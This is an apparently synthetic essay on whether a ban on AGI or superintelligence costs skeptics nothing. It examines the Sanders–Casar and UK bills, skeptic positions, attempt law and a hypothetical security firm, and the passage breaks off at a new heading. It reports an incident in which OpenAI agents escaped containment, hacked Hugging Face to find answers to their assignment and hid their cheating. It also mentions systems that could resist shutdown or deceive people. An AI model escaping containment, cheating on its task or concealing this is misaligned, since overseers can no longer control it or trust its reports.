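# Is a ban on AGI cheap insurance for people who think AGI is impossible?

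## The proposed bans and the people who think AGI cannot be built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence means a system that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2025 and 2026, a campaign to ban such systems moved from an open letter to bills in the United States Congress and the British Parliament.

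Most of the campaign's supporters ("stop advocates") fear that people would lose control of a superintelligent machine, perhaps fatally. They also have an argument for skeptics, who think that nobody can build AGI or superintelligence, that present methods cannot produce it, or that the terms do not describe a coherent goal. Stop advocates argue that if the skeptics are right, a ban forbids nothing that anyone could do, so skeptics lose nothing by supporting it and are protected if they turn out to be wrong. Many skeptics reject this argument, replying that a real ban would burden people with inspectors, penalties and political side effects whether or not AGI ever arrives.

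### What the two words mean

Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires better than human performance, but only at work people pay for. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, compare this with a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A popular enough product might earn the money while doing only a few things well, and a system that did most jobs better than people might never earn it if competitors drove the price down.

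"Superintelligence" has a more stable meaning. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the open letter that began the campaign, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". But this meaning has started to change too. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

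The current bills name superintelligence, not AGI, yet people on both sides often discuss them as bans on AGI. Part of the reason is logical. A system that outperforms all humans at nearly everything also matches them at most things, so anyone who thinks AGI impossible must think superintelligence impossible too. (The reverse does not hold. A person can expect machines as able as people and doubt that anyone will ever make them much abler.)

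Another part is the route that AI companies expect to take. They hope that a system about as good as their own researchers will do AI research and design its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that happens, AGI is the last stage before superintelligence, so a government that wants to prevent superintelligence has to step in at AGI or earlier. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment firm SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming very soon but that superintelligence was the goal.

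*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's American bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people is AGI on the ordinary definition, so this wording would ban AGI as well. News reports of the finished bill mention only AI that exceeds human ability, and that wording would not cover a system that only matches it.

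### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now work as agents that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are less reliable at open-ended work, where no test or proof can confirm that the answer is right.

Some industry leaders now say that AGI has arrived, or may have. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Definitions of AGI are so loose that two people could agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether he was right.

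The two camps also disagreed about an incident in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a test. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the assignment OpenAI had given them. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, Axios reported. Stop advocates took this as an early case of people losing control of their machines, while the computer scientist Cal Newport saw it as plain negligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that OpenAI took a common technology that millions of programmers use without much trouble, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran a large number of agents with poor containment. Both accounts fit the events, so the incident does little to settle whether superintelligence is possible, though it had a large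 political effect.

### The proposals

The shortest proposal has the widest support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a 30-word statement. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

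The ban is therefore temporary on paper. But the conditions for lifting it make little difference to someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible. Scientists who shared that view would never agree that anyone was going to build it safely, so the ban would stay in place.

The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's petition with the same text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories, whom it calls the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Particle.news' *Hundreds Sign Cross-Spectrum Call to Prohibit Superintelligent AI Development* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

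These people oppose one kind of AI, superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's press release for the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers praise AI tools that could help with humanity's most pressing problems. This distinction matters to the case for a ban because it is far easier to argue that people lose nothing from a ban that covers only superintelligence. But the statement is 30 words long and has none of the provisions of a law, such as penalties, an agency to enforce it or a test for deciding which systems count.

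Two bills of September 2026 do have such machinery. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sponsored the American one. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day Astra was released, and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, cited recent hacking by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as proof that companies were losing control.

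*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill's two main parts. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and it would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had put safety rules in place. The pause deserves a skeptic's attention even more than the ban does, because advanced AI already exists.

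Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Others who worry about superintelligence did not endorse it, including Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI. He credited the sponsors with taking the matter seriously but wanted a more measured approach, Roll Call reported. The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Congress has not passed it. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

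ControlAI, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, wrote the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in Parliament on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can do serious damage to the country's security because it can disable or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition is unusual in leaving out human-level intelligence, so a system could meet it without being better than people at most intellectual work. The draft also restricts precursors, which are the resources, skills and research aims that the drafters expect to lead to such a system.

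Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for support. The government had already declined to back the bill, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was open to narrower measures on national security risks.

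Bills of this type very rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November, but MPs seem never to have reached it. The Welsh MP Ben Lake secured a debate on 19 November, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes as the first in the Commons chamber on the regulation of advanced AI.

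No ban is in force in either country, and neither bill looks close to passing. The bills are still the best guide to what a ban would involve, because they specify what would be forbidden, who would check and what would happen to offenders.

### Three kinds of skeptic

Skeptics disagree with one another about as sharply as they disagree with stop advocates.

Some people hold that AGI is impossible in principle. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings. To reproduce what that system does, an engineer would need a mathematical model of it that a computer could run. But they argue that complex systems keep changing in ways that no such model captures, and that computers can run only mathematical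 models. They conclude that AGI can never be built on any hardware.

One objection is that a machine might match what people do without copying how they do it, as aircraft fly without flapping. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a system trained on examples of human behaviour is still a model of that behaviour, and that past examples are a poor sample of what people will do next. If they are right, neither better engineering nor more computing power will help.

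Newport's doubt is more practical. Newport argues that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. If one is, Newport thinks it will take many more key inventions, and that making large language models bigger will not be nearly enough. These models are trained on huge amounts of text and underlie today's chatbots and agents. Newport sees talk of models that design better models as an old trope of Silicon Valley futurists and a way to avoid the technical details.

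New events can count against Newport's position more easily than against Landgrebe and Smith's, because Newport's is partly a forecast about a particular technology. Since Newport published it in September 2026, AI has solved several famous mathematical problems. Those results are some evidence against a low estimate of present methods. They do not refute Newport, because machines can check proofs but most intellectual work cannot be checked that way. The essay that expresses these doubts also calls for intervention against the AI companies.

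The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender write that the term AGI has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology that is about to appear. They argue that its definitions shift to suit whoever is raising money or promising a new age, and they quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitting that he has no pithy one-sentence definition. On this view, the question of whether AGI is possible has no good answer, because nobody has said clearly enough what would count as AGI. Further progress in AI does not answer this objection. If a company announces that its latest model is AGI, Hanna and Bender can reply that the announcement only shows how loosely the term can be applied.

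These differences matter because the offer of free insurance assumes that the skeptic is certain the law will never apply to anyone. Landgrebe and Smith are close to certain of that, at least for a law that forbids only the finished machine. Newport leaves open that somebody may one day build superintelligence by other means, so for Newport the same law might eventually forbid something real. Hanna and Bender worry instead that a law against something nobody can define might forbid nothing, or whatever an official decides to call AGI.

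## The argument that a ban costs a skeptic nothing

Stop advocates often say that people would give up little under a ban, though they usually say this to everyone, not to skeptics in particular. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control a superintelligent machine, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), "Not doing things is very easy." He added that people could still have the economic and scientific benefits of AI by building narrow systems for specific jobs such as curing a disease. PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal under its proposal.

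These promises suit a listener who thinks AGI is possible and worries about losing the benefits of AI. The argument for skeptics goes further, to the claim that if nobody can build AGI, a ban sacrifices nothing. No leading stop advocate seems to have set out this argument in full, in print or in a public debate, so the steps below are a reconstruction.

The closest Parliament came to this argument was on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the House of Lords to consider an international moratorium on superintelligence. He repeated a colleague's point about the committee on fertility treatment that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the early 1980s (Hansard, 2026). Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. By Hunt's account, they could then keep embryos alive for only two days, so the rule forbade something nobody could yet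 do. Hunt thought the rule had settled public fears and given British embryo research an advantage over its competitors.

The 14-day limit on embryo research only partly supports the advocates of a ban. When Parliament made the limit law in 1990, nobody could keep an embryo alive that long, but Parliament also set up an authority to license and inspect embryo research, including research that stayed well inside the limit. The limit was also unusually easy to apply because it only required counting days, whereas there is no agreed test for AGI. By 2016 researchers had kept embryos alive for 13 days, so the limit had begun to matter in practice. A skeptic doesn't expect that to happen with a ban on AGI.

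### The argument in steps

1. Nobody can build AGI.
2. A ban on AGI forbids only building AGI.
3. So a ban forbids nothing that anyone could do.
4. So a ban costs nothing.
5. So a skeptic has no reason to object to a ban.

The argument works equally well with "superintelligence" in place of "AGI". It is appealing because it starts from the skeptic's own premise that AGI is impossible. Stop advocates do not believe this premise and only ask what would follow if it were true. A skeptic who dislikes the conclusion therefore has to find the mistake in a later step.

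Even if AGI is impossible and a ban on it would prevent nothing, the ban would still take time and money, because laws also burden people who never break them. Airline passengers who carry no weapons still queue at the scanners and pay for them in their fares. If a government banned AGI, somebody would have to check that nobody was building it, and inspecting a data centre takes just as long when there is nothing to find.

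In the insurance analogy, the premium is everything a ban would cost anyone if AGI cannot be built. A skeptic who runs a bakery might pay almost none of it and still object to other people having to pay.

Stop advocates cannot promise skeptics that a ban on AGI would go unenforced while also relying on it to prevent a catastrophe. A stop advocate could argue that nobody needs to police a crime that cannot happen. If Parliament outlawed perpetual motion machines, the police would not form a squad to look for them, but only because they do not believe such machines can be built. Stop advocates want a ban because they think someone may well build AGI, and a law that nobody enforced would give them no protection.

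### Indifference and support

Even if every step of the argument worked, it would show only that a skeptic has no reason to object to a ban. It would not give the skeptic a reason to sign a petition or vote for a bill.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, illustrated the difference in a debate with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Doom Debates, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025; transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). Ball accepts that the laws of physics allow dangerous AI, so he is not quite a skeptic. But he put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot.

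Ball then imagined a law that would send every new frontier model (one of the most advanced models of its day) to the US Supreme Court. The justices would vote in public on a single question, whether the model was likely to take over the world. Ball said he would be "unconcerned" by such a law but would not really support it.

The most obvious reason for an indifferent skeptic to support a ban is doubt. Someone who is only fairly sure that AGI is impossible can value a ban as protection against being wrong. If that protection really had no downside, even the slightest doubt would be enough to justify supporting the ban.

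But doubt also complicates the argument. A skeptic who admits that AGI may be possible also admits that a ban might prevent something that could be built, and must ask whether that would be a loss. Ball expects that by about 2030 AI will be better than any human at coding and legal reasoning and will have largely solved mathematics, and he thinks such a system could be very good for people. Someone who shared those hopes but doubted that the system would ever arrive would lose from a ban if it turned out to be possible, which is the case the insurance is meant to cover. So a skeptic with doubts has a reason to support a ban only if they also think AGI would probably be dangerous.

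A skeptic who is certain that AGI is impossible might still support a ban out of goodwill towards people who fear it. Tegmark cited a poll in which 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The skeptic could defer to such a widespread fear, much as a parent checks under the bed for monsters to calm a child. This is a decent motive, but it depends on the ban requiring little sacrifice and calming people instead of persuading them that the danger is real.

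*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) suggests another motive for supporting a ban. It rejects the argument, made by some enthusiasts, that the world should accept worse climate change for now in order to develop superintelligence, which would then solve the problem. The paper argues that we do not have enough reason to think such a machine is close to justify the risks of trying to build it. A skeptic could go further and welcome a ban because it would stop companies from wasting electricity and money on something the skeptic believes will never exist.

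That is a coherent reason to support a ban, but it does not fit the argument that a ban is free. This skeptic wants the law to stop something companies are doing. If the law stops them, it forbids something possible, and somebody bears the cost.

### Laws against the impossible

Skeptics most often attack the claim that a ban would forbid only the building of AGI. In the magazine *Persuasion*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, called for an international treaty against superintelligence. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, replied there in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, under the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist."

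Kaplan disputes the stop advocates' claim that banning something impossible would restrict nothing. He writes that no test separates superintelligent systems from current ones, or research that leads towards superintelligence from research that does not. He concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related research and take today's leading models off the market.

"All" is probably too strong. Lawmakers could set a limit on something they can measure, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, and allow everything below it. But any such limit would also restrict work unrelated to superintelligence, and some advocates of a halt want to ban much more than the finished machine. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the case to research on more efficient algorithms. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a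 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how a government could halt research that might lead to AGI taking control from humans. A ban on working towards AGI can restrict people even if AGI is impossible.

Even a law that mentioned only the finished machine would also apply to some people who never finished one, because courts punish attempts. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which covers England and Wales, a person commits an attempt by intending an offence and doing something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. The person may be guilty under section 1(2) "even though the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible".

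The leading case is *R v Shivpuri*. Customs officers arrested Pyare Shivpuri after he took delivery of a suitcase, and he told them he believed it held heroin or cannabis. Chemists found only snuff or similar harmless plant matter. Handling snuff is not a drug offence, but the jury convicted Shivpuri of an attempt, and in 1986 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the conviction. To do so, it overruled its decision from the year before in favour of a woman who had bought a video recorder she believed was stolen. The judges held that guilt for an attempt depends on what the person meant to do and how far he had gone.

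The 1981 Act applies to any offence serious enough for a Crown Court trial. If Parliament made it such an offence to build superintelligence, trying to build it would become a crime as well unless Parliament provided otherwise. (American federal law has no general rule on attempts, so Congress would have to write one into the ban.)

To a skeptic, a company trying to build AGI is in much the same position as Shivpuri, sincere and well advanced in an attempt that is certain to fail. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company meant to build the forbidden system, which would be easy if it advertised superintelligence as its goal and hard if it only wanted a better chatbot. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the company had gone beyond mere preparation. That is an odd thing to prove about a machine nobody can build, because no training run would be closer to AGI than any other.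 The court would have to rely on experts who thought AGI was possible.

The comparison with Shivpuri is imperfect because heroin exists, and he would have committed the full offence if his suitcase had contained it. Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody will ever build AGI, whatever equipment they use, so on their view the company is more like someone who tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll. The English Act has no exception for hopeless methods and relies on prosecutors to use common sense. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American states' criminal laws, lets a judge reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, when the conduct was inherently unlikely to lead to a crime and posed no real danger to the public. But a judge would dismiss a case against an AI company on this ground only if the judge already agreed with the skeptic.

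English witchcraft laws, though not part of the debate about AI, illustrate how much can depend on that. Under the Witchcraft Act of 1604, a court could sentence a person to death for killing or laming someone by witchcraft, or for consulting, feeding or rewarding an evil spirit. Someone who tried to injure another person by witchcraft and failed could get a year in prison, with regular hours in the pillory.

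A ban on something impossible can still harm people. Nobody can kill by witchcraft, but historians usually estimate that English courts hanged about 500 people for witchcraft under the 1604 Act and the statutes before it. Nobody could observe the crime, so courts relied on things they could observe. They took a wart for the place where a spirit had sucked blood, and a cat or a toad for the spirit. Some questioners kept suspects awake night after night until they confessed. Villagers who correctly believed that witchcraft was impossible were no safer than those who feared it.

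The Witchcraft Act of 1735 repealed the 1604 Act, ended prosecutions for witchcraft, and made it an offence to *pretend* to have such powers, with a maximum prison sentence of a year. Nobody was hanged under the later Act, but it had victims too. In 1944 a court jailed the medium Helen Duncan under it for nine months. Both Acts concerned the same powers, which were as impossible in 1604 as in 1735. But by 1735 most educated people had stopped believing in them, so Parliament directed the law at frauds instead of witches.

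A law against an impossible crime can still harm people, and how much harm it does depends on what its enforcers believe, and hardly at all on what the skeptic believes. This doesn't mean that inspectors of AI companies would behave like witch-hunters. Stop advocates have much better grounds for their fear than witch-hunters did, including machines that exist and keep improving, and AI companies can afford good lawyers.

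Ball made a related point about a future model he called GPT-7. He expected all nine Supreme Court justices to find that it would not take over the world, if that were the only question they had to decide. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block the same model if the legal test were the looser one of whether it could be dangerous or eliminate jobs.

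Tegmark's proposal also leaves much to the judgment of officials. He said in the debate that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system was safe before releasing it, much as drug companies do with medicines, and the requirements would be light for harmless products such as translation software. Tegmark expected that only the race to superintelligence would slow noticeably. A skeptic, who thinks that race leads nowhere, would lose little if the experts could distinguish a step towards superintelligence from an ordinary improvement in a useful product. But a skeptic who thinks no such steps exist will doubt that the experts could make this distinction.

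### Bengio and the burden of evidence

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio questions the argument's premise that AGI cannot be built. He notes that nobody knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend, and that the worst outcome is human extinction. With stakes that high, he argues, people should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that most arguments against worrying fall far short of this, and that many are only the intuitions of people who feel sure.

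Bengio thinks that people who believe AGI is impossible often confuse what a machine is with what it can do. A machine may solve problems better than people without being conscious or having "true" human intelligence, and the danger comes from what it can do. Machines' abilities have been rising for decades, and computers already beat people at many specialised tasks. Bengio sees no scientific reason to think that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, and he concludes that science cannot rule AGI out.

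This is a good reply to people who say that AI merely predicts the next word. It is a weaker reply to Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument is about what machines can do. A rising trend will not persuade someone who believes there is a proof that it must stop, so to answer them Bengio would have to find a flaw in the proof.

People on both sides have cited the same episode as an example of strong evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, and the physicists worried that each reaction would set off more. They did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead.

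Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that nobody has done such a calculation for superintelligence. Leading scientists instead warn that they see no technical means of controlling it. Maciej Cegłowski, a skeptic, told the story a decade earlier in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He said the physicists could trust their answer because nuclear reactions follow fairly simple laws, which the physicists knew well.

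Nobody has found such laws for intelligence, which makes it hard to be certain in either direction. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it "completely baseless" to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same reasoning would have dismissed a forecast of the wheel, since nobody knew how to make one before it was invented. Hattiangadi may be right that the date has no sound basis, but not knowing how to build something is a poor reason for being sure that nobody ever will.

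Many skeptics would accept that, because they never claimed to be sure. A safety researcher who commented under Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* agreed that large language models will not lead to superintelligence, but urged Newport to say openly if he thought superintelligence was fundamentally impossible, "like time-travel". Newport does not say that it is. For skeptics who think AGI is far off, Bengio adds that laws and treaties can take decades to put in place and that nobody knows when AGI will come, so waiting until it is close may be too late.

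Bengio's argument therefore supplies the doubt that the case for a ban lacked, which gives skeptics a reason not to be indifferent. But he wrote against people who see nothing to worry about, and a person can worry about AGI and still think a ban is a bad remedy. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that making companies get approval in advance carries "an enormous cost", and that those who want such a system have to show that the cost is justified.

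One can agree with both men, and think that nobody has ruled out AGI and that nobody has shown that a ban's benefits would outweigh its downsides. If a ban had no downsides, Bengio's argument would be enough, because any doubt that AGI is impossible would justify one. If it has downsides, a skeptic needs to know how large they are and how much doubt would justify accepting them.

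## What the proposed bans would forbid even if AGI never arrives

For a skeptic, the least restrictive ban would forbid only the finished machine. If nobody can build superintelligence, nobody could ever break it. Stop advocates have little use for such a law because it would take effect too late. When Alex Sobel introduced his bill in the Commons, he described superintelligence as "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", Pinsent Masons reports. If he is right, police could arrest the engineers once the machine was running but could not stop the machine.

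Sanders and Casar's bill would have a new federal agency supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to its one-page summary. The summary defines superintelligence partly by its ability to overthrow the US government, so destroying it would be difficult.

Drafters therefore add precursor rules, which apply before anyone has built the forbidden system. Governments similarly track enriched uranium instead of waiting for someone to assemble a bomb. But physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows what a superintelligence would require, and some skeptics think it can't be built at all. Chips, hacking agents and research programmes already exist, so a rule against them restricts people whether or not any of these would lead to superintelligence.

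### The British bill

The section numbers below refer to ControlAI's draft of May 2026, which has 42 sections. The bill that Sobel introduced in September defines superintelligence in the same words, except that "capabilities" is now "capability". Pinsent Masons describes the bill as combining a ban, controls on precursors and new criminal offences, as the draft does.

Section 3 defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state. Section 2 defines an "AI system" as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A self-spreading program that learned to disable police computers could perhaps qualify as superintelligence. So superintelligence as the law defines it might be possible even if superintelligence in the ordinary sense is not.

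Sections 4 to 6 divide precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. A resource is a measurable input, and the Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one. Large suppliers would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for. Using a large amount of computing power would not in itself be a crime.

A skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four: breaking into computers, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Each requires the system to be able to act without meaningful human direction. Some of the definitions are broad. A system has the money skill if it can earn enough to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", so an agent that ran an online shop and paid its own hosting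 bill would qualify. Dangerous technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which covers nearly every vehicle.

An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or more feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, which means letting AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy when it influences the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each major stage. The research covered includes proposing hypotheses, making training data and designing AI chips.

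Under section 14, anyone who intentionally pursues an accelerant commits a crime and faces the same penalties as someone who builds superintelligence. Section 17 sets these at up to life imprisonment for a person, and for a company a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A skeptic on trial might argue that nothing can make an impossible machine more likely, so no research goal fits the definition of an accelerant. A judge would probably answer that Parliament had settled the matter by naming automated AI research in the Act.

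### A security firm under the British bill

Suppose that superintelligence is impossible, and that nobody can build even the machine described in section 3. Banks and hospitals pay a thirty-person firm in Leeds to break into their computers and tell them how it got in, an ordinary, legal business called penetration testing. The firm trains a freely available model to find software flaws unaided. The agent confirms each flaw by using it to break into a copy of the client's system, and the training rewards it when it succeeds.

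The agent is an AI system under section 2. It also has the hacking skill that section 5 defines as the ability to gain *unauthorised* access, even though every client of the firm has given permission. The section concerns what the agent is able to do, and an agent that can break in with permission can also break in without it.

Section 7 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. The firm's managers have never thought about superintelligence, but they would still be covered, because section 7(2) treats any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Section 13 counts an improvement as material if an expert would call it meaningful. The firm is training the agent to get better at breaking in, so it seems to commit the full offence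 as soon as training begins. The prosecutor would not need the law on attempts that caught Pyare Shivpuri.

Under section 7(3), it is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits of any kind, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was an adjunct to research for other purposes. The firm would be guilty even if it proved that it had fixed a security flaw in a hospital's patient records.

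The prosecutor could also charge the firm with recklessness. Recklessness requires a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, which the firm either failed to consider properly or took when a reasonable person would not have. Under section 8(2), the court presumes a substantial risk if the work has materially improved a precursor skill. The draft leaves open whether a defendant may rebut the presumption. If rebuttal is allowed, the firm could call Landgrebe and Smith as expert witnesses. But even if the jury fully believed them, it might still have to convict, since improving a precursor skill already counts as facilitating superintelligence.

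Section 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against improving the precursor skills. These must include training methods that do not reward the skills, but the firm makes its product by rewarding one of them. The precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why they restrict no more than necessary. A sensible minister could therefore impose lighter precautions on a small firm. Section 7 has no such flexibility, and the draft offers no licence for defensive work.

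Section 14 would apply only if the agent also did AI research. It might apply if the firm let the agent invent its own practice exercises, a common way to train models, without a person approving each stage.

£18 million would probably be several years' revenue for a firm of this size. The engineer who ran the training could in theory go to prison for life. A judge would have to consider the engineer's role and any steps taken to reduce the risk, so a life sentence is hard to imagine, but a lawyer advising the firm would have to mention the possibility.

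Section 22 gives individuals a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The firm's bookkeeper might be able to show all of this, but the engineer probably could not, because the engineer knew what the agent was for.

The skeptic's premise that AGI is impossible might help the firm contest forfeiture. On conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of anything used in or produced by the development of "an ASI system", but the defence could argue that no such system ever existed.

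The firm could still rent an equally capable agent from a company in California. The draft does not apply to work done wholly abroad, and although it forbids people to deploy a finished superintelligence, it has no general ban on using a system with a precursor skill. British hospitals could therefore still use such an agent to test their defences, and attackers could still use one against them. The government's own cyber-defence agency could not easily develop one in the firm's place, because the ban also binds the Crown.

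ControlAI has good reasons to worry about hacking agents. A system that escaped human control would probably need to break into computers to stay free, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being superintelligent. Even a convinced skeptic might want a law on who may train such agents. That law could license firms like the one in Leeds without mentioning superintelligence. ControlAI could also add an exemption for defensive security in a few lines, which would remove this problem but would not change the online shop's situation.

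### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's early summary would have banned AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and any AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced, S. 5493, is narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

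The best systems of late 2026 plausibly fit the early wording. They match people at programming, mathematics, translation and answering medical questions, which is a broad range by most standards. The summary also doesn't specify which people a system has to match. If the standard is a typical adult rather than a leading expert, models met it on many tasks years ago. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing in court that Astra didn't fit the wording, because its president had said on the day of release that the model might qualify as AGI.

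Whether the same systems fit the later wording depends on who chooses the list of tasks. They might beat most people in most university exams. They would do worse on a list of paid jobs, because much paid work is open-ended and AI is still unreliable at it. The later definition probably does not cover today's models, but a company would be relying on a court to choose a list on which its models fall short.

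The bill's precursor rule is much more likely to cover them. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company.

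The six capabilities include automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and getting around restrictions and hacking into computers. Roll Call also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, a rule against systems that can deceive humans would cover Pluribus, a program that bluffed professional poker players in 2019.

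Schlangen points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". A press release is not a legal finding, but in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but they would find it harder to argue that no leading model automates any AI research.

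Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The pause does apply only to systems above a certain size, but the precursor rule, as Reason describes it, applies to any system with a listed trait.

The security firm would be worse off in America than in Leeds. It could neither train nor rent an agent, and its investors would break the law by funding it. The criminal penalties, which also cover reckless violations, go up to 20 years in prison. The early summary also included penalties for attempts and a "corporate death penalty", which would presumably mean dissolving the company.

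In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. It could restrict current work, though Newport, who dismisses talk of models designing better models, might expect it to restrict almost nothing. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest thing it defines is the rule on automating AI research, and companies already do some of that.

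### Limits on computing power

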